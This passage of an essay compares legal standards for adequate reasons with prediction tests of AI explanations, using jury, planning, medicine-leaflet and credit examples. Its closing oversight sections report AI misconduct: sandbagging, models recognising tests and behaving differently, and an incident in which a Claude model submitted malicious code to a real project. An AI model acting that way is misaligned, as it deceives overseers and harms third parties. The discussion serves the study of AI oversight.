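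A federal trial judge found this persuasive and ordered Illinois to sentence Free again. The appeals court reversed him. Posner (1994), in *Free v. Peters*, made two main criticisms of the survey. A written exam on an imaginary case is very different from a trial, where jurors spend days hearing witnesses, lawyers and the judge. Zeisel also had no control group that received clearer instructions, so he could not tell whether people did badly because of the wording, because the exam was too hard, or because the rules were too complicated for anyone to explain simply.

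Judge Bauer, who agreed with Posner, added that jurors argue, pool their memories and correct each other, so a fair test would let people discuss the instructions before answering. Lawyers and judges also remove some easily confused people during jury selection.

The court had another reason to rule against Free, which would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. In an earlier case about the same survey, it had held that accepting Zeisel's findings would create a new constitutional rule, and prisoners generally cannot use a new rule to reopen a final judgment.

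The criticism about the control group is fair, as it would be for a test of AI explanations. But Zeisel's survey could be evidence that jurors misunderstood, even if it could not show why. Judge Cudahy recognized this in his dissent. If nobody could write an instruction that people understood, he wrote, "our troubles may have just begun". He would have sent the case back so that someone could run the missing comparison. A linguist had already testified that better wording was possible.

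Bauer's point about discussion is plausible too, but Weeks's jurors had been deliberating for hours when they wrote their note, and they still did not know the rule.

The judges also held Zeisel's evidence to a much higher standard than the presumption he was challenging. Posner wanted a control group and a realistic setting before he would believe that jurors misunderstood, but nobody had to test the presumption that they understood. Ritter (2004) argues in *Your Lips Are Moving...but the Words Aren't Clear* that neither history nor research supports the presumption. She wants courts to suspend it until someone drafts new standard instructions and shows in tests that people understand them.

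### Six hundred jurors in Michigan

Kramer and Koenig's study, published before Free's appeal, avoids several of the problems with Zeisel's. They gave a questionnaire to real jurors in Detroit and Lansing immediately after their trials, so the jurors had seen the witnesses and discussed the case. Of 882 people asked, 600 responded. The researchers compared jurors who had heard a particular instruction with people who had not. A juror in a murder trial, for example, could count as uninstructed for the questions about assault. For rules that every criminal jury hears, the comparison group was about 50 people who had come for jury duty but never served.

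The table shows the percentage who answered correctly. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Statement | Correct answer | Not instructed | Instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| You must be 100% certain to convict | False | 26.5% | 30.9% |
| A reasonable doubt must rest only on the evidence, not on conclusions you draw from it | False | 48.0% | 31.8% |
| Second-degree murder requires planning | False | 71.5% | 83.5% |
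| Voluntary manslaughter requires strong feelings and no time to stop and think | True | 67.6% | 89.3% |
| An assault must include physical injury | False | 49.6% | 32.3% |

The results can be scored like a prediction test, by the share of the possible improvement each instruction produced. The manslaughter instruction produced about 67%, while the reasonable doubt instruction produced only 6% on the question about certainty. Across the questionnaire, instructions clearly improved answers on eight questions, made them worse on one and had no statistically significant effect on thirteen.

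Some of these failures may be less serious than they look. The researchers deliberately chose instructions that judges thought were confusing. Only 31 people heard the assault instruction, so one confused jury could account for the fall. Kramer and Koenig also concede that the reasonable doubt instruction never mentioned percentages. It told jurors to think about the kind of doubt that would make them hesitate over an important decision in their own lives, and someone could understand that and still be confused by "100% certain".

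The study had no group with better wording, so Posner could have made the same complaint about it. But the study does make it harder to blame jurors' mistakes on the artificial setting or the lack of discussion.

Some of these mistakes help defendants. A juror who thinks she must be completely certain will acquit too often. In death penalty cases the errors seem more one-sided. Early findings from *The Capital Jury Project* indicate that many jurors misunderstood sentencing instructions in ways that favored a death sentence.

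Kramer and Koenig point out that courts ordinarily uphold a conviction if the instructions were legally correct, even if the jurors did not fully understand them. Michigan's results therefore did not by themselves entitle anyone to a new trial. Lawyers developed standard instructions partly to prevent successful appeals. A judge who replaces approved wording with something clearer risks such an appeal, so the safest response to a confused jury is to reread the same instructions.

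### Whether plain wording is enough

Some states have since rewritten their instructions. Grixoni and Demir (2025), in *Reading or Listening Between the Lines*, tested plain-language instructions from Utah on 60 people from undergraduate courses, randomly divided into five groups. Everyone heard the instructions, but some also read along and others read the text beforehand. The groups also differed in whether people could keep a copy while answering questions about imaginary cases.

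People with a written copy of the instructions did slightly better, as did people who read the instructions before hearing them rather than at the same time. With about a dozen people per group, these differences could easily be due to chance. In Michigan, jurors with written copies also scored higher across the whole questionnaire (58% against 49%), but few juries had received them.

The participants' reasoning is more informative than their scores. Some misinterpreted the instruction but still gave the right answer, and people had trouble applying the instructions to less straightforward cases. Similarly, some of Baer's participants predicted an AI's outputs well but then described the wrong rule. A few easy true-or-false questions would not reveal these misunderstandings.

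### Texts that companies have to test

A company that sells a medicine in the European Union must consult patients about the leaflet in the box rather than presume they will understand it. *User test*, a presentation by Sherwood, an assessor at Sweden's medicines regulator, quotes the EU directive, which requires the leaflet to "reflect the results of consultations with target patient groups" so that it is legible, clear and easy to use. Testers check whether people can find a piece of information, understand it and act on it.

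The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Readability testing and bridging* describes the usual way to test a medicine leaflet, a structured interview with people who might take the medicine. The agency's reason is that potential patients can best judge whether a leaflet is readable and useful. English judges, by contrast, decide for themselves whether a planning letter would be clear to an informed reader.

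These rules are well established. *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026), from Croatia's medicines regulator, HALMED, still refers companies to the European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009). European regulators provide standard templates for leaflets, but a company that uses one still has to consult patients. In Weeks's case, by contrast, the Supreme Court's earlier approval of Virginia's standard jury instruction helped defeat his complaint that his jury was confused.

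User testing can also work for an explanation of a decision. The European Medicines Agency publishes summaries of how it decided to approve each medicine. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (2013) tested one of these summaries on 40 members of the public, in four rounds of 10, using questionnaires and interviews to see whether they could find and understand the key points. Testing in rounds lets writers fix a passage that confuses the first ten readers and try the new version on ten others, which is close to the comparison that Posner wanted from Zeisel.

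The FDA "sometimes requires" a company to test whether people understand the proposed label of a nonprescription drug, according to its *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010). Testing matters most when a drug that used to require a prescription no longer does, because there may be no doctor to correct a misreading. The Pink Sheet's *Label Comprehension Guidance May Improve Switch Outlook* reported that experts warned companies might have to run significantly larger and more expensive studies. In a separate article, the same trade publication reported that an FDA social scientist advised companies making this switch to include people with low literacy in their studies.

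### Why regulators test leaflets but courts do not test instructions

A drug company has to test its leaflet before regulators will approve it, and it pays for the test as part of the cost of getting a profitable product to market. Nobody had to test the instructions before Free's trial, so he had to produce the evidence afterward and defend it against the state's lawyers.

Leaflets are worth testing because many people read the same text. Judges also reuse standard instructions in trial after trial, so one good test could benefit thousands of defendants. But the inspector wrote Mrs Porter's planning letter for one dispute, and testing it on a panel of readers would have cost a lot for a text that nobody would use again.

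Patient leaflets and jury instructions differ most in what happens after a failure. If patients misread a draft leaflet, the company rewrites it before anyone takes the wrong dose, but if jurors misread a standard instruction, every prisoner whose jury heard it has an argument for a new hearing. Rehnquist and Posner both worried about this, reasonably, since witnesses die and victims' families expect cases to end. That worry is a much weaker reason not to test instructions for future trials. Michigan's study shows that such testing is feasible. The state bar's own committee on standard instructions helped write the questions, and royalties from its work helped pay for the research.

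### Where explanations of AI decisions fit

A lender's refusal letters are more like medicine leaflets than jury instructions. The lender profits from its model, chooses the wording, reuses the same few phrases and can test them before sending the letters. Before it writes "length of residence" to thousands of people like Ana, it could show the phrase to ten potential applicants and ask what they would check in their files. If most of them didn't think of checking the date they moved in, the lender could try "You have not lived at your current address for long enough, according to our records" on ten more. Such tests would also catch the mistake that most often weakened the explanations in Nahar's study, which was writing for other developers.

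If a lender tested its refusal letters and found them confusing, it could send clearer ones without reversing any refusals. The test results could reopen past refusals only if the law treated a refusal as invalid whenever the applicant had misunderstood the reasons. Lenders would then have the same motive as the courts to avoid finding out whether people had understood.

Neither Regulation B nor the Court of Justice's ruling in CK's case requires a company to test its explanations on anyone. If Ana sued over a confusing letter and offered a survey as evidence, she could be in much the same position as Free. She would be wise to test a clearer letter on a second group, since the lender's lawyers would ask whether better wording would have made a difference.

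The comparison with leaflets is weaker for self-explanations, because a language model can write a new explanation for every applicant. A company could test only a sample of them, and good results would show that the model usually writes clearly, not that Ana's explanation was clear. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, much as European companies must consult patients again after certain changes to a medicine.

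Leaflet testing also assumes that the leaflet is true. Testers check a patient's answers against the leaflet's text, whereas a prediction test compares a person's answers with what the model does. All ten readers in a leaflet test might understand Ben's letter perfectly without learning about the secret deduction for his neighborhood.

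## Cases where the two standards disagree

An explanation can satisfy both standards, only one of them, or neither. The table below has one case of each kind. Reasons count as adequate here if they let the affected person understand and challenge the decision and could lawfully support it.

| | Predictive | Not predictive |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Ana's lender gives length of residence as the main reason and encloses her scores, the points table and the pass mark | An inspector lists Mrs Porter's hardships and finds that together they outweigh the harm |
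| Inadequate | A lender tells applicants that it refuses everyone from three districts | A lender tells Ana that she did not meet its internal standards |

Ana can use the points table to check her lender's arithmetic and dispute the date of her move. A predictor with the table gets all ten altered applications from the earlier test right, compared with six without an explanation. A letter about internal standards would help neither Ana nor the predictor. Regulation B rules out that wording, and it would give the predictor no reason to change any of his guesses.

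A reader of the district lender's letter who knows an applicant's address can predict the decision every time, so the letter has an NSG of 1 however badly the reader guessed before. The letter might also satisfy Regulation B's rule on notices, because the reason it gives is specific and true. Selbst and Barocas (2018) point out in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that a lender can honestly cite a factor that stands in for race. But if this lender chose the districts to keep out one ethnic group, its refusals are illegal even if the letter describes them accurately.

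Svea Ekonomi, a lender operating in Finland, came close to this. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company refused a man credit based only on his age, sex, first language and rural home. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. Anyone with the company's points table could have predicted the refusal without knowing his income, because the company had not looked at his finances. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* reports that a tribunal found direct multiple discrimination.

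The complex formula in CK's case belongs in the same cell of the table because she could not understand it, even if the scoring it describes is lawful.

### Grounds without weights

The argument that adequate reasons need not be predictive has four premises.

1. Reasons are adequate if the losing party can tell why the decision went against them and whether they have a case for challenging it.
2. For that, they need the grounds of this decision, meaning the facts and rules the official relied on and how he settled the disputed points.
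3. To predict a decision on different facts, they would also need to know how much each ground counted and how much was enough.
4. An official can state his grounds without stating either of those things.

Reasons can therefore be adequate without settling how the next case will be decided. Suppose an official lets a family keep a mobile home in protected countryside because the mother is chronically ill, the family has no other site and a child attends the local school. He writes that these hardships together outweigh the harm to the countryside. Officials rarely use points, but suppose two did, and both required a total of 8 to allow the home. Official A gives 4 points each for the illness and the lack of another site, and 1 for the school. Official B gives 3 points for each of the three hardships.

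| Hardships in the next case | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 9, allow | 9, allow |
| Illness and no other site | 8, allow | 6, refuse |
| Illness and school | 5, refuse | 6, refuse |

Either official could honestly have written the letter. A council that wants to challenge it can make the same arguments whichever official wrote it, for example that another site is available or that schooling is legally irrelevant. But the council cannot tell from the letter what would happen to a family with no child at the school.

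The official had one case to decide and may never have considered whether two of the hardships would have been enough, so he may not be hiding anything. But a fixed scoring model already determines an output for every possible application, so a lender that leaves out the weights is withholding information that exists.

The best objection to this argument comes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who calls giving a reason "an exercise in generalization" (quoted in Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, *Lost in Translation*, 2023). If illness was a reason to let this family stay, it is also a reason to let a similar family stay, so an official who relies on it commits to deciding similar cases the same way. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues suggest that this may be partly why juries give no reasons, since a jury decides one case and perhaps should not set a norm for others. They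 also note that people use reasons to judge whether an appeal is worth the money, which is a prediction.

Schauer is right about cases that are at least as strong. Both officials would allow a family with the same hardships and a worse illness, and any reader of the letter could predict that. The letter helps much less when one of the hardships is missing. So adequate reasons usually let a reader predict some results, but often not the one the reader most wants to know.

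How firmly the official is committed also depends on the institution he works for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out that in ordinary life people do not normally feel bound to repeat a past decision, and can reconsider if they think they were wrong. English inspectors have to explain why they depart from an earlier decision, but a lender has no comparable duty and could replace its scorecard the week after it writes to Ana.

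Generalizing from a reason can also badly mislead people about software. Selbst and Barocas describe a real scorecard from the early years of the American notice rules. It gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for six months to almost a year and a half, and 27 points for a year and a half to almost three and a half years. Applicants could not get back to 39 points until they had lived there for seven and a half years.

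Suppose this lender refused a man who had lived at his address for a year and truthfully gave "length of residence" as the reason. He would probably conclude that he should wait, but if he reapplied a year later, his score would be three points lower. The notice would still be adequate, because the CFPB's commentary does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. Selbst and Barocas see no easy way to write a better notice, since a simple account of these rules would leave things out and a complete one would probably overwhelm the applicant.

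### Rules without justification

Conversely, an accurate description of a system's behavior is enough to do well in a prediction test, but it does not show whether a decision is justified. That depends on whether the decision-maker had a good and lawful reason for following the rule behind the decision. Two decision-makers can follow the same rule when only one has such a reason, and the same description would fit both.

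A credit union whose charter allows it to lend only in certain parts of a city might reject every applicant from the same three districts as the lender in the table. The same predictions would be correct for both, so their letters would get the same score on a prediction test, even though the credit union is obeying its charter and the other lender may be breaking the law.

Selbst and Barocas call being able to simulate a model a "remarkably flat and functional definition of understanding". They accept it as a minimum, but say that people also want to evaluate the model. They distinguish two complaints that critics often conflate: that a model is inscrutable, meaning too complex for anyone to follow, and that it is nonintuitive, meaning people can follow its rules but cannot see why they make sense. Better descriptions make a model easier to follow, but may not help people see why its rules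 make sense.

They also point out that the wrong may lie in how a model is used. One lender might use a forecast of default to set interest rates that cover its risk. Another might use the same forecast to find people in poorly served neighborhoods who will accept a higher rate than their risk warrants. People can see that the second lender is exploiting its customers without understanding the model, and predicting the model's forecasts would not reveal the exploitation.

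One objection is that people can often judge a rule as soon as they know what it is. Once it was clear that Svea Ekonomi gave points for being a woman, nobody needed an explanation of the company's motives to judge the rule. Selbst and Barocas discuss a case in which researchers found that a model treated asthma as lowering a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors could see that this was dangerous. The asthma patients in the data had done better because they went to the hospital sooner and received more immediate care, and a hospital that trusted the model might have given such patients less care.

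Selbst and Barocas reply that the doctors supplied the judgment themselves, from what they already knew about asthma. That works when a rule is obviously sensible or obviously wrong, but machine learning is valuable largely because it finds unexpected patterns. If the model had relied on skin cancer instead, the doctors might not have known how to judge it. In another of their examples, employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. An employer could describe a hiring rule based on that pattern in one sentence, and people would still disagree about whether it was fair.

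Intuition can also make a false explanation convincing. Selbst and Barocas wrote about a model that, like the one in Colin's study, told huskies from wolves by the background. While writing, they disagreed about which animal was in the snow until they looked it up. They concluded that people would have found the explanation just as convincing with the animals swapped.

The objection is therefore strongest where the law has already decided whether a factor should count, as it has with sex and race. In those cases, a good description is most of what is needed. With web browsers, or Ana's time at her address, someone still has to ask why the factor should count.

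### The case for justification

Selbst and Barocas think the answer can be found in records of how people built the model. A lender has to choose what to predict, for example whether a customer will default or how much profit she will bring in. It also chooses which data to collect and how much to spend on finding information about people with thin credit files. Developers could document these choices and publish the records in an impact statement or produce them if someone sues. Ana might learn from such records whether anyone had checked that people who moved recently are less likely to repay. She could not learn that from the points table, even though she could use it to predict every decision.

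They wrote in 2018 that existing laws and technical methods went no further than describing how a model operates. Some European regulators ask for more. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, cites guidelines under which a company should say why it considers the categories of data it uses pertinent, and reports that Berlin's data protection authority has required a company to justify an automated decision.

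Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identify four purposes of giving reasons in law. The first is to improve decisions, since having to write reasons makes officials decide more carefully, and an official who cannot find a good reason may change his mind. The second is to treat the person affected as someone who deserves an answer, and the third is to let her challenge the decision. The fourth is to strengthen the authority of the system, partly by holding officials to account and partly by guiding people's future behavior. Prediction matters mainly for guiding behavior, so a prediction test measures only a small part of what reasons are for.

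*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) argues that software explanations are unlikely to serve the first three purposes. A program that generates an explanation after the fact does not make the model re-examine the decision, and it lists influential features without arguing that the decision was right. But it may be very good at making people trust the system. The paper warns that this trust would lack the careful decision-making that normally earns it, and concludes that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good.

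Their point about careful decisions is too strong. A model cannot be embarrassed by a bad explanation, but its builders can choose a simpler model if they know they will have to explain it. Selbst and Barocas think this has happened in American lending, where modern credit scores appear to avoid the convoluted rules of the old residence scorecard, probably because lenders have to give reasons.

Górski goes furthest in separating the two tasks. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (the arguments that support it). Technical explanations of AI, he says, are often like a description of a judge's neurons firing, which nobody expects a judge to provide. He thinks a refused borrower should receive the facts of her case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument leading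 from these to the decision. He calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction", because a company can comply formally while its customers learn nothing they can use.

Górski bases this partly on the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which entitles borrowers to a clear explanation when their assessment involved automated processing. The explanation must cover the significance and effects of the processing as well as its "logic", which he takes as support for a broad reading. He is surely right that most borrowers could do little with a page of SHAP values. But his claim that weights are of no use to consumers isn't always true. Ana's points table consists of weights, and she could learn more from it about how to get the loan than from several paragraphs of contract law.

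### When the system does not follow its justification

Górski suggests that a language model could write these justifications from the borrower's file and the output of technical explanation methods. He acknowledges that such models invent facts and proposes adding logical rules that express what experts know about the scoring system.

An explanation can mislead even when it contains no invented facts. Suppose Ana's lender replaces its scorecard with a complex model and uses a language model to explain her refusal. The explanation is that she moved recently, that the lending terms allow the company to consider stability, and that short residence suggests less of it. Every statement could be true and the argument could be lawful, even if the scoring model refused her for another reason. She might then correct the date of her move, apply again and be refused again.

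Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, raise this problem for litigants whose judges use AI to help decide cases. Litigants who do not receive the system's real reasoning may spend their effort attacking factors that hardly mattered. Metikoš and van Domselaar also note that researchers can often produce several plausible but contradictory explanations of the same model. A company could presumably base a respectable justification on any of them.

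The comparison with judges supports Górski's argument less than it seems to. A judge may well begin with a hunch and look for arguments afterward. But she can change her decision if the arguments turn out to be bad, and lawyers will hold her to them in later cases if she publishes them. A justification attached to a scoring model has neither effect unless the lender arranges for it. The lender could have a loan officer reconsider any refusal that she cannot justify. It could also run a prediction test to check whether the model treats other people as the justification implies, by changing Ana's time at address and seeing whether the result changes.

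This objection defeats a justification that replaces the technical explanation, but it is much weaker against one that accompanies a faithful explanation, which is what Górski says he wants.

### Readers and averages

The two standards also involve different readers. A planning letter is written for people who took part in the dispute, while most prediction tests use volunteers who have never seen the system. A volunteer might do badly on a prediction test based on Mrs Porter's letter only because he had never heard of the Green Belt.

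A borrower is somewhere in between. She attended no inquiry and has seen nobody else's application, so a court would have less reason to assume that she can fill the gaps in a short letter. But she knows her own life, so if the letter wrongly says that Ana has lived at her address for two months, Ana will notice the mistake at once, while a volunteer will accept it. A prediction test on volunteers could therefore underrate a letter that would be very useful to her.

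A judge normally considers one set of reasons and one challenger, while a researcher needs many predictions to calculate an accuracy and usually reports an average. Suppose ten people each get six out of ten predictions right without a letter. One letter raises all of them to eight. Another raises five to ten and leaves the other five at six. The averages are identical, but the second letter didn't help half its readers. This can easily happen, since only some participants in Baer's study benefited from fully correct heatmaps.

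Whether a good average makes up for explanations that don't help some people depends partly on why people should get explanations. Metikoš and van Domselaar compare several theories of fair procedure. On a cost-benefit view, explanations are worth providing if they prevent enough mistakes to cover their cost, so a lender could reasonably accept a letter that doesn't help half its customers if a better one would be very expensive. On a rights-based view, each person is entitled to a fair procedure regardless of the overall benefit to society, so customers who learned nothing have a complaint even if the average is excellent. Courts that hear individual challenges are closer to the rights-based view, although an English court will overturn a decision for defective reasons only if the defect caused substantial prejudice.

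### Pass marks and remedies

A judge must decide whether reasons are adequate, while researchers report a score, and nobody has established how high that score must be. Ana's original letter raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, which is half the possible improvement. That may be enough for someone who wants to know roughly what the lender cares about, but far too little for someone deciding whether to pay for another application. Because the score also depends on the test cases, a regulator that wanted to set a pass mark would have to specify those cases too.

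The law's yes-or-no answers have the disadvantage of hiding how close a case was. The Court of Appeal and the House of Lords disagreed about whether the reasons in Mrs Porter's letter were adequate, but the final ruling is only that they were. A developer who wants to know whether slightly less detailed reasons would also have been adequate has to infer it from the opinions.

If a decision-maker fails the legal test, a court may quash a planning permission, send a decision back to an agency or order a company to explain itself. In Svea Ekonomi's case, the tribunal dealt with the unlawful grounds by prohibiting the company from repeating the practice, backed by a conditional fine of €100,000. Finland's data protection ombudsman dealt with the missing explanation. According to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, the ombudsman ordered the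 company to change how it processed data for credit assessments and to tell the applicant about the logic of its automated decision, its role in the refusal and its consequences for him.

The ombudsman's order to explain would not have been enough by itself. If the company had sent the man its complete points table and changed nothing else, he could have predicted its decisions perfectly, but it would still have refused him the next time he applied.

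Failing a prediction test has no legal consequence by itself. A company may rewrite its explanations, or a researcher may publish the result and try another method. If Ana's lender tested its letters and found that they did not help anyone predict its decisions, it would not have to send her another letter.

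## Which standard better serves oversight of capable AI systems

Ana wants to know why a lender refused her a loan, but the lender's credit manager is responsible for all its loan decisions. Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with an AI agent that reads applications, asks for missing documents, decides who gets a loan and pays out the money, all on its own. The manager oversees the agent but can't redo all its work, so she has to depend partly on its explanations.

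Her job includes four tasks, and neither standard suits all of them.

| Task | What the manager needs to know | Standard that fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action beforehand | What the agent will do if she agrees | Prediction |
| Catching an error | Which facts and rules a decision depends on, so that she can check them | Legal adequacy |
| Deciding how far to rely on the agent | Where it tends to go wrong | Prediction |
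| Answering to applicants | Why this person got this result | Legal adequacy |

Suppose the agent asks for permission to clear a backlog of 400 applications overnight because people have waited too long. That is a good reason, but the manager can't use it to predict what the agent will do about applications with missing payslips. She needs to predict that before she agrees.

Someone can predict an AI system's error without recognizing it as an error. A manager who knew the system well might correctly predict that it would refuse Ana, but never notice that Ana's file has the wrong date for her move. If the stated reasons include the date, the manager can check it against Ana's tenancy agreement.

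She can decide how far to rely on the agent without predicting every output. If she knows that it often misjudges self-employed people, she can read their files herself.

### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Lawmakers postponed these duties, among others, to December 2027.

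Monitoring includes detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". People can recognize unexpected performance only if they expected something else, so this duty fits the prediction standard well. The power to override an output is closer to the legal standard, because the manager needs grounds for thinking the output is wrong. Article 14 does not require anyone to explain a refusal to Ana, since Article 86 and the GDPR cover such explanations.

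Article 14 does not specify how to measure any of this. The developer has to supply the system in a form that enables people to understand it, but the article does not require a test of whether actual overseers do. European law does require such a test for medicine leaflets. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the Act concentrates on developers and does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. For example, a manager with 400 files and one evening to review them will probably rely on the agent regardless of the instructions in its handbook.

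The strictest rule in Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. They check the match itself, so they do not need to predict the system's behavior or believe its explanation. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work.

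### The case for prediction

Someone who thinks overseers should rely mainly on the prediction standard could argue as follows.

1. An overseer can prevent harm only if she steps in before the system acts, or soon enough afterward to undo what it did.
2. To step in on time, she has to anticipate what the system will do in situations it has not met yet.
3. If she can anticipate its behavior, she will notice when it is about to make a mistake.
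4. Prediction tests measure how well she can anticipate its behavior.

If these premises are true, developers should choose the explanations that most improve people's predictions. The first two premises are hard to dispute for actions such as paying out a loan, which the lender may not be able to reverse. But two older experiments suggest that people who can predict a model may not notice its mistakes, and that prediction tests can miss differences that matter when people make real decisions.

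*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its output. The model appeared to use either two features of each apartment or eight. Its predictions for typical apartments were the same in every version, so only the presentation varied.

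People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. But they did not follow that output any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without a formula, even though everyone would have done better on typical apartments by copying the model.

The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. They could have used it to work out why the estimate was so high, but seeing the formula seems to have distracted them from how odd the apartment was. In the fourth experiment, the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference essentially disappeared.

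One strange apartment, invented by the researchers, is a narrow basis for a general conclusion about transparency. But the result held in a second experiment with 750 new people and lower prices. The people who understood the model best were among those who corrected it least, which is a serious problem for the third premise.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction test with a real decision. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each plate's nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers either by showing four similar plates or by listing the main ingredients it had recognized. One group predicted the AI's answer, while another saw the AI's answer and made their own decision.

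| Task | Accuracy with similar plates | Accuracy with ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding, when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding, when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A researcher who ran only the prediction test would have concluded that the two explanations were equally good. But similar plates were clearly better for oversight, because people who saw them were much more likely to reject the AI's mistakes. People's preferences didn't reliably show which explanation helped more, either. Most predictors preferred the similar plates, but most of the people making decisions preferred the ingredient lists, which left them worse at spotting errors.

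This was arguably a poor prediction test, because the researchers told predictors the true fat content of each plate. Anyone who always gave the right answer would have matched the AI on about 75% of plates, and the predictors did worse than that. Concentrating the test on the AI's mistakes would not have separated the two kinds of explanation, because when the AI's explanations were wrong, predictors scored 40% with similar plates and 41% with ingredient lists.

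Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ because a prediction test forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can skip it. Only 65 people made decisions with explanations, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

Both experiments are several years old and used very simple systems. Later results are mixed. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reviews studies in which lists of influential features, or counterfactuals, did little to improve how people relied on an AI. He points out that people in such studies were also no better at predicting the AI. The explanations may have failed to help anyone understand it, in which case the studies don't show whether understanding an AI helps people rely on it appropriately. This is a fair defense of the prediction standard against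 those studies, but not against Poursabzi-Sangdeh's, in which people predicted the simple model better and still missed its mistake.

Some newer explanations have done better. Buijsman cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025), who found that people over-relied on AI less when explanations were designed to make its answers easier to check. He also describes an experiment by Spatola (2024) in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who received only answers relied on it more than those who also received explanations, and kept relying on it after its accuracy fell.

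A lender could measure this benefit directly by putting some wrong decisions among the manager's files and counting how many she catches. It should also count how many correct decisions she overturns, since she could catch every error by rejecting everything. A prediction test measures neither, but it is useful for finding out whether she knows what she is approving.

### Predicting a stronger player

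A chess player can't predict the moves of a much stronger opponent. If she could, she could play those moves herself and would be just as strong. She can still predict with great confidence that she will lose.

The credit manager may be in a similar position with a capable agent. She can't predict how it will detect a forged payslip, because it may notice things she would miss, but she may be able to predict that it will detect most forgeries. A prediction test for such a system should therefore focus more on results and limits, which are mostly what an overseer cares about, than on individual steps. For example, she could be asked whether the agent will ever pay out a loan without her approval, or lend to someone whose debts are above the lender's limit.

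However, the chess player can predict the result only because she knows that her opponent wants to win. If someone had bribed the grandmaster to lose, her prediction would be wrong, and she might not notice from the moves, because a strong player can lose subtly. AI developers have a similar worry about sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Transformer, an AI news site, quotes OpenAI's admission that if its GPT-6 Astra model tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". An overseer cannot assume that a system is pursuing the goal she gave it if she is supposed to check that.

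### Failures that tests miss

Suppose a tester runs the lending agent on 1,000 applications and sees no serious failures. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, a clean run would still happen about 5% of the time. So the test can't confidently rule out a rate just under 0.3%, which would mean nearly 3,000 serious failures a year for a lender with a million annual applications. The calculation assumes that the test applications are a fair sample of real ones, and they are least likely to represent the unusual cases where failures tend to occur.

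OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly concedes that an absence of observed failures in the company's own tests does not establish reliability across settings. A prediction test has the same limitation, because an explanation may let people predict all 1,000 results correctly but omit the condition that makes the agent fail.

More testing will not fix this if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. The evaluation group Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra and found higher rates of test awareness. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior were therefore not substantial evidence about its alignment (whether its goals match what people want). OpenAI likewise advises readers to consider its findings on test awareness when interpreting the absence of observed failures.

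This resembles the secret deduction for Ben's neighborhood, where the false letter predicted every result as long as Ben's address stayed the same. If a model detects that every test case is a test, an explanation that omits this detection can predict every result in the test and then fail in ordinary use. The tester can't change this factor as easily as she can change an address, because she may not know how the model detected the test.

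Asking a model what it thinks of an action may not help much in predicting whether it will take that action. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

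Someone who used that opinion to predict the model's conduct would often have been wrong. The model had not broken a promise, because it had called the action harmful without saying that it wouldn't do it. An overseer should therefore ask the system what it will do and check the answer against what it does. Newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to tell how much their conduct in ordinary use had improved.

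### The case for reasons

Reasons can help an overseer even when she could not have predicted the decision. A grandmaster can explain a move after playing it, and a weaker player who would never have found the move can often see that the explanation is right. If the lending agent records that it refused someone because the employer on his payslip does not exist, the manager can look up the employer, even if she did not expect the agent to check.

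Reasons are also useful because people can record them, challenge them and use them against whoever gave them. The Supreme Court could reject Lanier's reasons for striking Eddie Hood because they were on the record and lawyers could compare them with his treatment of white jurors.

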